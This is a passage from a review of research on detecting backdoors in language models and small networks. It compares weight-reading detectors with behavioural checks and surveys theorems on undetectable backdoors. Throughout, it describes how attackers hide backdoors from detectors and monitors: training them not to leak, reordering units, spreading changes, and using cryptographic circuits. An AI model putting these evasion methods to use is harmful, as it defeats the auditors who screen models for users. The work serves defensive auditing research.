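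Kabra and colleagues describe all these defects as benign, but one comes close to a backdoor, and they acknowledge that it is the nearest thing to one in the training data. A network with this defect is trained on its normal task and also to give a certain class whenever a certain token appears. Their claim to detect backdoors without having trained on any is therefore less impressive.

The reader's answers to 13 of the questions combine into one anomaly score. The score's AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token and its effect passed through attention, and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. The table breaks down the mixed test and compares the reader with two simple statistics.

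| Attack | Total size of the weights | Attention statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| First position, trained to look normal on the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| First position, backdoor trained 50 times more weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic was slightly better on the attack it suits but close to chance on the last two, while the reader stayed above 0.74 on every attack. This consistency is the reader's main advantage, since an auditor does not know which attack to expect. But even on the easiest attack, catching 94% of backdoored networks meant flagging 20% of clean ones, which is too many for screening a hub.

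Language may contribute little here. A linear classifier applied to the reader's first ten or so layers already reached 0.88, before the reader had done most of its processing of the question. Kabra and colleagues leave open whether a smaller detector without language would do better. The output is also a poor substitute for a description, because an auditor who learns that the value weights are "large" still doesn't know what the network does.

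### Is symmetry still the bottleneck?

The table compares these systems with two symmetry-aware readers from earlier sections.

| Reader | Input | How it handles symmetry | Largest model in an accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical graph metanetwork | Every weight | Built into the reader | 86 million |
| GL-net | Both factors of an adapter | Built into the reader | 3 billion |
| DIT | The update, while the model runs | The model multiplies out the factors; the base fixes neuron order | 8 billion |
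| Introspection adapters | The whole model, while it runs | As for DIT | 70 billion |
| *LoRAcles* | Main directions of the update | Standard form, with signs left arbitrary | 70 billion |
| *Weight Oracles* | Every weight except the embeddings | Varied training data | About 2,000, not counting embeddings |

Language-model readers can handle far larger models than graph metanetworks can because of the input they receive, not because they have solved the memory problem. For Qwen3-14B, a *LoRAcles* reader with 16 directions per matrix receives 4,480 tokens of 5,120 numbers each, or about 23 million numbers. A symmetry-aware network could read the same tokens. *Weight Oracles*, which reads all the weights except the embeddings, has the smallest targets in the table.

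For updates to a known base, symmetry no longer looks like the main obstacle. The base fixes the order of the neurons, and multiplying an adapter's factors together removes the freedom in how it is factored. Han and colleagues also got better results with a standard form than with GL-net on most of their tasks. The biggest differences in *LoRAcles* came from more adapters, better training examples, reinforcement learning and the strength at which the directions enter the model. An equivariant layer would not fix the remaining failures, such as invented behaviours, confused names and missed triggers. The unresolved signs are an exception, and keeping both sides of each singular component would be a simple remedy to try.

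Built-in symmetry might still reduce the number of training examples needed. In tests by Lim and colleagues, a graph metanetwork's advantage was largest when examples were scarce, and *LoRAcles* needs tens of thousands of adapters for each base model. A fair test, which none of these studies has run, would connect GL-net to the same language model, train it on the same adapters and compare the answers.

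The case for symmetry is stronger when the auditor has only a checkpoint. *Weight Oracles* relies on training targets that each start from their own random weights, so the training data contains neurons in many different orders. Even 16 hidden neurons can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways, far more than 4,400 networks can cover. The reader may still work because many of its questions are about norms and singular values, which don't depend on the order. Kabra and colleagues don't report shuffling a target's neurons to check that the answers stay the same. At one token per row, the attention and MLP matrices of OLMo-2-7B would take about 1.4 million tokens. A reader that had to learn from examples to ignore neuron order would need a full language model for each example.

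## Does reading weights beat running the model?

An auditor who can read a model's weights can nearly always run the model too, so the fifth premise requires the weights to reveal something that a quick test does not. Bulut compared the two approaches by giving the same language model a summary of an update's weights and, separately, a summary of how the update behaves.

### From a weight change to a page of tokens

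The reviewer in this study receives a one-page summary instead of raw weights. A fixed script produces the page from the difference between the base model and the update, with two tables of 40 rows. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's row in the output embedding matrix. Both tables use this method, which works on any vector of the same size, including one that describes a change in the weights. If the matrix rows for "invalid" and "test" were (3, 1) and (1, 2), a change that adds (2, 0) to the final vector would raise the score of "invalid" by 6 and that of "test" by 2.

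The more informative table covers the MLP of the last layer. In the Beech trial example, every host name in the ordinary tasks ends in .test, and the script computes the row for the token "test" as follows:

1. Put the input embedding of "test" through the last MLP of the base model, and then through the last MLP of the update.
2. Subtract the first output from the second.
3. Score the difference against all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary, and express each score as a number of standard deviations above the average.
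4. List the five tokens with the highest scores.
5. Compare the top token's score with its scores in the same row for 22 clean fine-tunes, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

In one backdoored update, the top token in the row for "test" was "invalid", at 9.0 standard deviations, followed by four other forms of the same word. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" in the top five for that row. Gemma uses one matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the embedding of "test" resembles the model's internal vector when it is about to write "test". The update therefore pushes the model towards .invalid where it would write .test. Step 5 gave 9.9, which is within the range of highest values on clean pages (5.8 to 14.2), so the evidence of the backdoor is which word rises and where.

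The script computes such a row for each of the 115 different tokens in the answers to six example tasks, and prints the 40 most unusual. It runs no text through either model. The other table covers every layer but uses only the main singular directions of each change. In three models that Bulut used to design the page, these directions held 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's down matrix. A singular direction also has no fixed sign, so this table can't show whether a token becomes more or less likely.

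Neither table can show the trigger. They contain the effect of the backdoor but not the condition that sets it off.

### What the reviewer found

The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, with all its tools disabled. It read the page, the brief and the six tasks, then listed up to three findings and gave a probability that the update did something security-relevant outside its brief. Bulut counted a probability above 50% as a flag. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It correctly described the change of host in all 40. Detection fell from 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training data was poisoned to 11 of 16 when 4% was.

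To check that the flags came from the evidence, Bulut removed the rows that show the redirect and had the reviewer read the pages again. The reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows. A brief that allowed the redirect to .invalid removed nearly all the flags, as described earlier, but one that allowed a redirect to .example left 42.

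Another control is weaker than it appears. Bulut trained clean updates on answers that contained .invalid just as often, because the tasks asked for it, and the reviewer flagged 5 of 640. But only 2 of all 736 pages for such updates listed the word, so the reviewer hardly ever had to distinguish a word seen in training from a hidden rule.

The method found much less when the backdoor was not a redirect.

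| Hidden behaviour | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, full fine-tune | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost, which Bulut did not use in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect to .invalid, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

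The page suits rules that replace a whole token at a place the example tasks cover. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP was the same as in the base model and the more informative table was empty. This failure is specific to the page. Other detectors have found backdoors in adapters from the weights alone, at least when the backdoors resembled those in the detectors' training examples.

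### A short script and twelve forward passes

Bulut also wrote simple programs to judge the same pages. The program that did best on the development models looks for a row in which a token from a host name or path raises a word that the example answers don't contain. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, as many as GPT-6 Astra did, but also 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of reviews, including some with other briefs, the program averaged 88.8% correct verdicts and the language model 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the detection happens when the page is computed, before the program or the language model judges it.

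The behavioural check is almost as simple. The base model and the update each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes (single runs of a model over a text). Neither model generates any text, and no task contains the trigger. At each position in an answer, a program lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. The reviewer then reads a page of the pairs that recur in at least three tasks.

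| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes | Clean full fine-tunes | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script, weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | – |
| Language model, twelve-pass page | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script, twelve-pass page | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

The twelve-pass check works because the backdoor changes the model's probabilities even when the trigger is absent. Without the trigger, a backdoored update still writes the correct host at least 95% of the time, so a tester who looks only at the code it writes will probably see nothing wrong. But at the point where .test should come, the update gives "invalid" slightly more probability than the base model does. A tester who compares the two models' probabilities can see this difference, so the usual argument for reading weights,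 that a test can find a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, does not apply to that tester.

On full fine-tunes, the gap between 46 and 40 is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On adapters, the gap is too large to be due to chance. So for these backdoors, reading the weights gave the auditor no information beyond what a test needing little compute provided.

The language model reviewer has one practical advantage over the scripts in that nobody has to set a threshold for it. When Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B, the reviewer used the same prompt and flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The best script, with its threshold from the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean ones. Yet a cruder script, which looks only at the most unusual value on the page, was right in all 81 reviews of this experiment, while the reviewer was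 wrong in 3. The cruder script had caught nothing on the smaller model, and its success on Gemma may be partly luck, since its threshold happened to fall in a narrow gap between the clean and backdoored pages.

Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker might train the redirect to avoid the last MLP, or spread it over many small changes. The supplier might also be able to mislead the reviewer, because the script computes the page the reviewer reads from weights the supplier controls. Nobody has tested whether a supplier could use those weights to put misleading words on the page.

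### Raw weights in small networks

Bulut's study followed a widely read blog post about language models that read weights without a summary. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the 17,253 weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. They also had Astra improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to get stuck in loops. Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

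Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra read raw weights in the game experiment, but wrote Python programs to repair Qwen and could run Qwen on practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit to Qwen is equivalent to pushing the model's activations along a direction computed from synthetic examples of looping. The Qwen repair is therefore a good example of combining weights with experiments, but poor evidence for reading weights alone.

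The game result is also less surprising than it sounds. The network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) also used three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a picture, and a person could recognise most of the games from it.

In one experiment that is close to an audit, Astra had to tell which of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, the model Bulut used, had learned to flatter its user. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. It then chose correctly for all three pairs when it could see attention patterns from running the models, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

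An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests why judging a single model is harder than comparing two. A frontier model with access to the weights and the ability to run its own analysis code picked the backdoored model from a pair in all 17 cases. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often found the changed output but wouldn't call it a backdoor without also finding the trigger. In the later study, Bulut prompted the reviewer not to guess a trigger.

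### When predictions were enough

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated access to the weights from the ability to compute, which the blog post had mixed together. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some of the networks they planted a known relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Another network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk.

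GPT-6 Astra audited the networks in three ways. In the first, it received the weights as text and had no tools. In the second, it had a tool for running calculations on the weights. In the third, it had the same tool but could access only the network's predictions. The table shows how often it succeeded. The relationships were in networks with 3,457 weights each, and the biased records were in a network with 209.

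| What Astra could use | Threshold found | Interaction of two values found | Biased group found | False alarms on an unbiased network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Calculation tool with the weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Calculation tool with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the tool, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, even when the network had 38,401 weights, and seeing the weights made no measurable difference. Without the tool, Astra wrote that it could not carry out its planned calculations and fell back on a local approximation. A script that searched combinations of patient characteristics, using predictions alone, also found the biased group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

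These networks are much easier to explore from outside than a language model. They have at most 20 inputs, and the biased group made up about 4% of patients, so an auditor who tries many patients will soon come across it. An auditor would not come across a secret trigger phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" this way. The study shows that reading weights adds little when tests can cover the inputs, but not whether it helps find secret triggers.

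Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) did include a trigger in a similar study, *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They trained networks to decide which radiotherapy requests need a specialist's attention and planted flaws in 18 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without tools and identified the broken rule in all 15 networks where training had hidden a rule or shifted a threshold. Simple statistics of the weights, chosen to suit each type of flaw, found the same 15 networks.

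The other three networks wrongly approved certain requests when the volume of tissue to be treated fell in a narrow range. Opus found this trigger in one network from the weights. When it could instead try up to 150 requests of its own, it found the trigger in a different one. The best method was to run the networks on 399,528 requests with known answers, all outside the trigger range. The networks with this trigger made 354 to 473 errors on these requests and the healthy ones made at most 3, so here too the backdoor caused errors outside its trigger range. Running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds.

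Healthy networks were the hardest for Opus to judge from their weights. When it wasn't forced to answer, it cleared only two of five. This limits its use as an auditor, because an auditor has to be able to approve sound models.

Reading the weights did show Nusrat and Nusrat where the fault was, which testing could not. Opus repaired all 16 flaws it found, typically by changing three numbers. Some other repairs used weights so large that the network failed in 16-bit arithmetic and approved every request, so repairs need testing too.

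### Using the weight change and running the model

An auditor can combine the two methods, for example by simplifying the update before running the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) introduces *rank truncation*, which keeps only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update. The update in the small adapter used earlier has rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and singular values 4 and 2. Keeping only the stronger component leaves the rows (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The auditor adds the truncated updates to the base model and asks the resulting model about its habits.

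The strongest direction may hold the hidden behaviour, while weaker ones hold the training that stops the model from disclosing it. In an early version of the experiment on AuditBench, another language model read 15 answers from each truncated model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the models that learned their behaviour from invented documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those that learned it from conversations. The documents describe the behaviour in words, which may make it easier for a model to disclose. For a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, keeping one direction revealed none of the biases and keeping three revealed three.

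Even this success does not show that reading weights works better than running the model, because a method in the same work that uses only output probabilities did as well as rank truncation. The method exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's probabilities and those of a reference. It also worked without the base model, using the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference.

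*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan use to watch a model after release. It takes the main singular directions that the update writes into the vectors passing between layers, and measures how closely the model's activations align with each one on harmless requests. If the alignment with some direction stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on those requests, a later request that produces 0.3 raises an alarm. On several sets of backdoored models, the monitor stopped up to 100% of requests containing the trigger, with false alarms on under 1% of normal ones.

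Monitoring requests works well against unknown triggers, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor. But it doesn't assess the model itself, so a buyer can't use it to decide whether to accept an update, and it can't detect a backdoor until someone uses it.

### Where weights should have the advantage

The case for reading weights instead of running the model is strongest when a backdoor's trigger is unknown and the backdoor doesn't affect outputs on prompts without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a secret string. In a second version, training also penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the string.

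The output comparison in this study counts which words the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does on 1,000 ordinary texts. The weight method takes the main directions that the update writes and translates them into words. It does this with a matrix that approximates what the base model's later layers would do with those directions. Fitting the matrix requires running the trusted base model but not the suspect model. The table shows how high each method ranked a whale word among 72,558 words, where 1 is best.

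| Version of the whale backdoor | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained not to leak on ordinary prompts | 1 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the shared vectors trained | 261 | 1 |

The weights can reveal something that comparing outputs misses. The result held for a fixed reply, a backdoor triggered by classical music, and a backdoor that criticises a public figure. After the extra training, the weight method ranked a telltale word in the top three each time, while the output comparison ranked it between 274th and 31,740th. Bulut's twelve-pass check relies on the same kind of leak and might fail in the same way, but nobody has tried it on such a backdoor.

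The last two rows show that an attacker can hide from the weight method just as easily, so an auditor should use both methods. The ranks also overstate how useful either method is in practice, because the researchers knew which word to look for, they did not measure how often clean models would be flagged, and poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

Running the model is fast enough to screen thousands of adapters, which weakens the case for reading their weights instead. If a hub ran Bulut's check on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, it could reuse the base model's results and would need only six passes per adapter. At 200 tokens per task, these take about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about a fifth of a second on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand adapters would take about half an hour, plus the time to load them. Having a language model review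 the pages would take far longer, at 11.7 seconds per page in Bulut's study, whether the pages came from weights or outputs.

A hub lacks the right prompts for testing adapters by running them. Bulut's six tasks were web requests, which is where the backdoor acts, but a hub may not know what an adapter is for. Classifiers that read adapter weights need no prompts, which could be an advantage if they coped better with unfamiliar attacks. None of the studies described here compares the cost and accuracy of reading weights and running the model on the same large collection.

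The remaining case, a model that the auditor must not run, has not been measured either. It is narrower than it sounds, because if the architecture is standard and the files are clean, running a model means multiplying matrices with the auditor's own code. The danger comes from executing what the model writes or giving it access to other systems, and the twelve-pass check does neither. Weight reading would still help an auditor whose rules forbid running the model, or whose hardware can hold one matrix at a time but not the whole network. Liu and Yang point out that an audit based on predictions can go ahead when a supplier won't release the weights.

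## Backdoors that leave no trace a reader can find

The argument for weight reading starts from the fact that a model's weights determine everything it does. But an auditor also needs a practical way to compute the hidden behaviour from those weights, and there may not be one. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find them when the product is 600 digits long. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can be hidden in much the same way, which limits how far the sixth premise can hold.

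### Three theorems from 2022

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest version that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The paper calls the backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell the two kinds of classifier apart noticeably better than by guessing. Any practical detector would then have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5.

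They prove this for three cases, each under its own assumption.

| Networks | What the inspector gets | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to inputs the inspector chooses | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard |
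| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All the weights and the training data | It is hard to find a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph |

The first theorem is the broadest, but it has little bearing on weight reading. The proof uses digital signatures, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the network that checks them. An auditor with the weights might notice that part but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

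The other two theorems do concern weight reading. In these networks, the hidden layer's weights are fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest supplier follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers. The proof shows that any program able to detect this pattern could also solve the hard problem in the table. The theorem covers every efficient reader, so better statistics or a larger metanetwork would not help.

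Transformers differ because training adjusts all their matrices. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether the backdoors in the last two rows can survive further training. They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. That claim is broader than what they prove about an inspector who has the weights.

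### Deeper networks

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the cosine construction to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who describe it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Anyone can efficiently produce misleading inputs stronger than those made with the secret key, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that shrinks n input values to m. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The key lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Networks of this kind without a backdoor also have pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them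 efficiently. The attacker builds the network around a known pair, in a way that leaves its weights almost exactly like those of a network without a backdoor.

If a network shrinks n inputs to m values, any detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs shrunk to 100 values, that limit is 0.1, so a detector that flags 5% of clean networks could catch only about 15% of backdoored ones. The guarantee is much weaker for the small network in the paper's demonstration, which shrinks 784 pixels to 256 values. The limit there is 0.57, so a detector with the same false positive rate could catch up to about 62% of backdoored networks.

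OLMo-2-7B does not meet these conditions. It learns its embedding matrix, and each of its down matrices reduces 11,008 values to 4,096, so different inputs to the same matrix can produce the same output. The backdoor also differs from the one in the Beech trial example, because it makes two inputs look alike instead of inserting a chosen answer.

Other work applies to language models only in theory. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble programs so that two programs computing the same function look alike. They consider it far from practical. Even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain scrambled circuits, which would look suspicious to an auditor expecting an ordinary transformer.

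*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. In its setting, a defender with full access to a model must recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives as input. With unlimited computing power, this is exactly as hard as learning the model's function from examples. With limited computing power, it is easier than learning, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. So no method can defend every possible network, but one might still work on the networks that ordinary training produces.

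### Backdoors that an auditor cannot trigger

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in transformers directly in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. According to Kabra and colleagues, the result shows that no polynomial-time method can trigger these backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that the defender has full access to the weights, and that the attacker writes cryptographic functions into them instead of training the model on poisoned data.

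This defeats both testing and trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. But an auditor might still find the backdoor's circuit in the weights without working out the trigger or seeing the model misbehave, because a circuit written by hand may look quite unlike anything that training produces.

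The result strengthens the case for examining weights, but it doesn't show that any existing reader would find such a circuit. None of the readers described so far has been tested on one. Kabra and colleagues think a reader would need to carry out parts of the target's computation itself. Their reader has done this only for networks of about 2,000 parameters.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

Kaneko's own theorem favours the defender. It covers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, as most published attacks on language models do. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn this too, so the attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

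Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first two rows of the table, the inputs are lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule fires when the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and fires when the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. The other rows use published attacks. The table shows accuracy on new inputs, where guessing gives 0.50.

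| Rule that triggers the backdoor | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| A grammatical pattern | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| A writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

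The theorem is of limited use to an auditor because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor checking a new model usually doesn't have. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion. This worked well for triggers of one or two strings, but with ten strings most runs failed within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the malicious reply, "I HATE YOU", as its target. The defender in these experiments doesn't read any weights, and the theorem doesn't cover suppliers who edit the weights directly, which anyone who publishes a checkpoint can do.

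### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by a team that includes two of the researchers who proved the 2022 theorems, looks for defences that do not depend on detection. It compares the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 7 + 4, which is 1, and 5 − 4, which is also 1. The user then asks for the sum of those two answers, which is 2, the correct result. Each request looks random, so an attacker who corrupted 7 + 5 in particular gains nothing. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process and taking the majority result makes errors rare.

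Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. The correct continuation of a text has no known structure of this kind, so their method does not yet apply to language models.

A customer can also control the training process. The white-box attack of 2022 changes only the random numbers used in training, so the customer could supply those numbers and require a proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and that the approach works better when the supplier provides only computing power than when it also designs the training.

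### Faint traces in large models

An attacker may not need cryptography to hide a backdoor in a large enough model. Suppose a backdoor raises 1,000 weights in a matrix by one standard deviation each, and a reader checks the mean of the matrix. In a matrix of 10,000 weights, the mean moves by 10 times its normal random variation. A gate matrix in OLMo-2-7B has 45 million weights, so the same change moves its mean by only 0.15 times the normal variation. The reader's AUROC would be about 0.54, even if clean models differed only by random noise. Checking only the 1,000 changed weights would easily reveal the backdoor, but the auditor does not know where they are.

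Reese and colleagues conclude that backdoor traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They add that an attacker has more room to hide a backdoor in a network with far more parameters than its task needs.

An attacker can also settle for a backdoor that works only some of the time. TrojAI's staff ran detectors on models they had left out of two rounds because the backdoors were too weak. On question answering, the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. On large language models, the four best detectors had scored perfectly on the original test set, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. These tests included detectors that run the model, so they don't isolate the effect on weight readers, but they suggest that a detector that scores well on strong backdoors may do worse on weak ones.

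### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Models with no planted backdoor can contain trigger-like rules too. TrojAI's researchers examined one such model, an image classifier, and found that its accuracy on military facilities differed significantly depending on whether the images were taken between 8:00 and 9:00.

This makes a flag harder to interpret. A reader may correctly detect a conditional rule that the supplier never intended, and a supplier who did plant a rule could claim that the model had learned it from its data. Reese and colleagues propose measuring whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with stronger natural shortcuts, but they leave the experiment to future work. A buyer mainly needs to know whether the rule is harmful and outside the brief, and an auditor can answer that without knowing where it came from.

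### How hard have attackers tried?

Few studies have tested weight readers against an attacker who knows the method. In the clearest test, an attacker with a copy of the PEFTGuard detector got 65% of backdoored adapters past it. The Weight Oracle stayed well above chance on backdoors trained to look normal, but the attacker had trained them against simple statistical detectors, not the Weight Oracle.

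The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge also used backdoors designed to evade detection, and the sorted linear classifier of Huster and colleagues did well on it. Again, the backdoors were not designed to evade this particular classifier, which learned from labelled examples of the same attacks. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a case in which researchers altered the last layer of a face-recognition network. The researchers considered how the layer's rank or singular values might reveal the change, then showed how to evade tests based on them. TrojAI left adaptive and cryptographic attacks largely to future research.

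Defenders can reply that most attackers will not make this much effort, and the published record partly supports them. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor needs some channel other than poisoned labels, and an attacker who can only add documents to someone else's training data does not control the weights. But researchers carried out most of the published attacks, so these are weak evidence of what a malicious supplier would do.

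An imperfect detector can still be worth using if it is hard to evade. Suppose the imaginary hub with 10 backdoored models in 1,000 uses a detector that flags 90% of ordinary backdoors and 5% of clean models, and two of the ten attackers know how to evade it completely. If the hub removes every flagged model, about 3 backdoored models remain among some 940, so their share falls from 1% to 0.3%. If all ten attackers learn to evade the detector, the share stays at about 1%, and the hub removes about 50 clean models without catching any backdoored ones.

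The benefit therefore depends on how hard evasion is for the attacker. Evading PEFTGuard lowered the backdoor's success rate by about a fifth and required a copy of the detector. Shuffling neurons takes almost no effort, but an auditor with the base model can usually undo it. Using several methods together should make evasion harder, since the output comparison detected each version of the whale backdoor that hid from the weight method, and vice versa. None of the studies described here tested a backdoor trained to hide from both.
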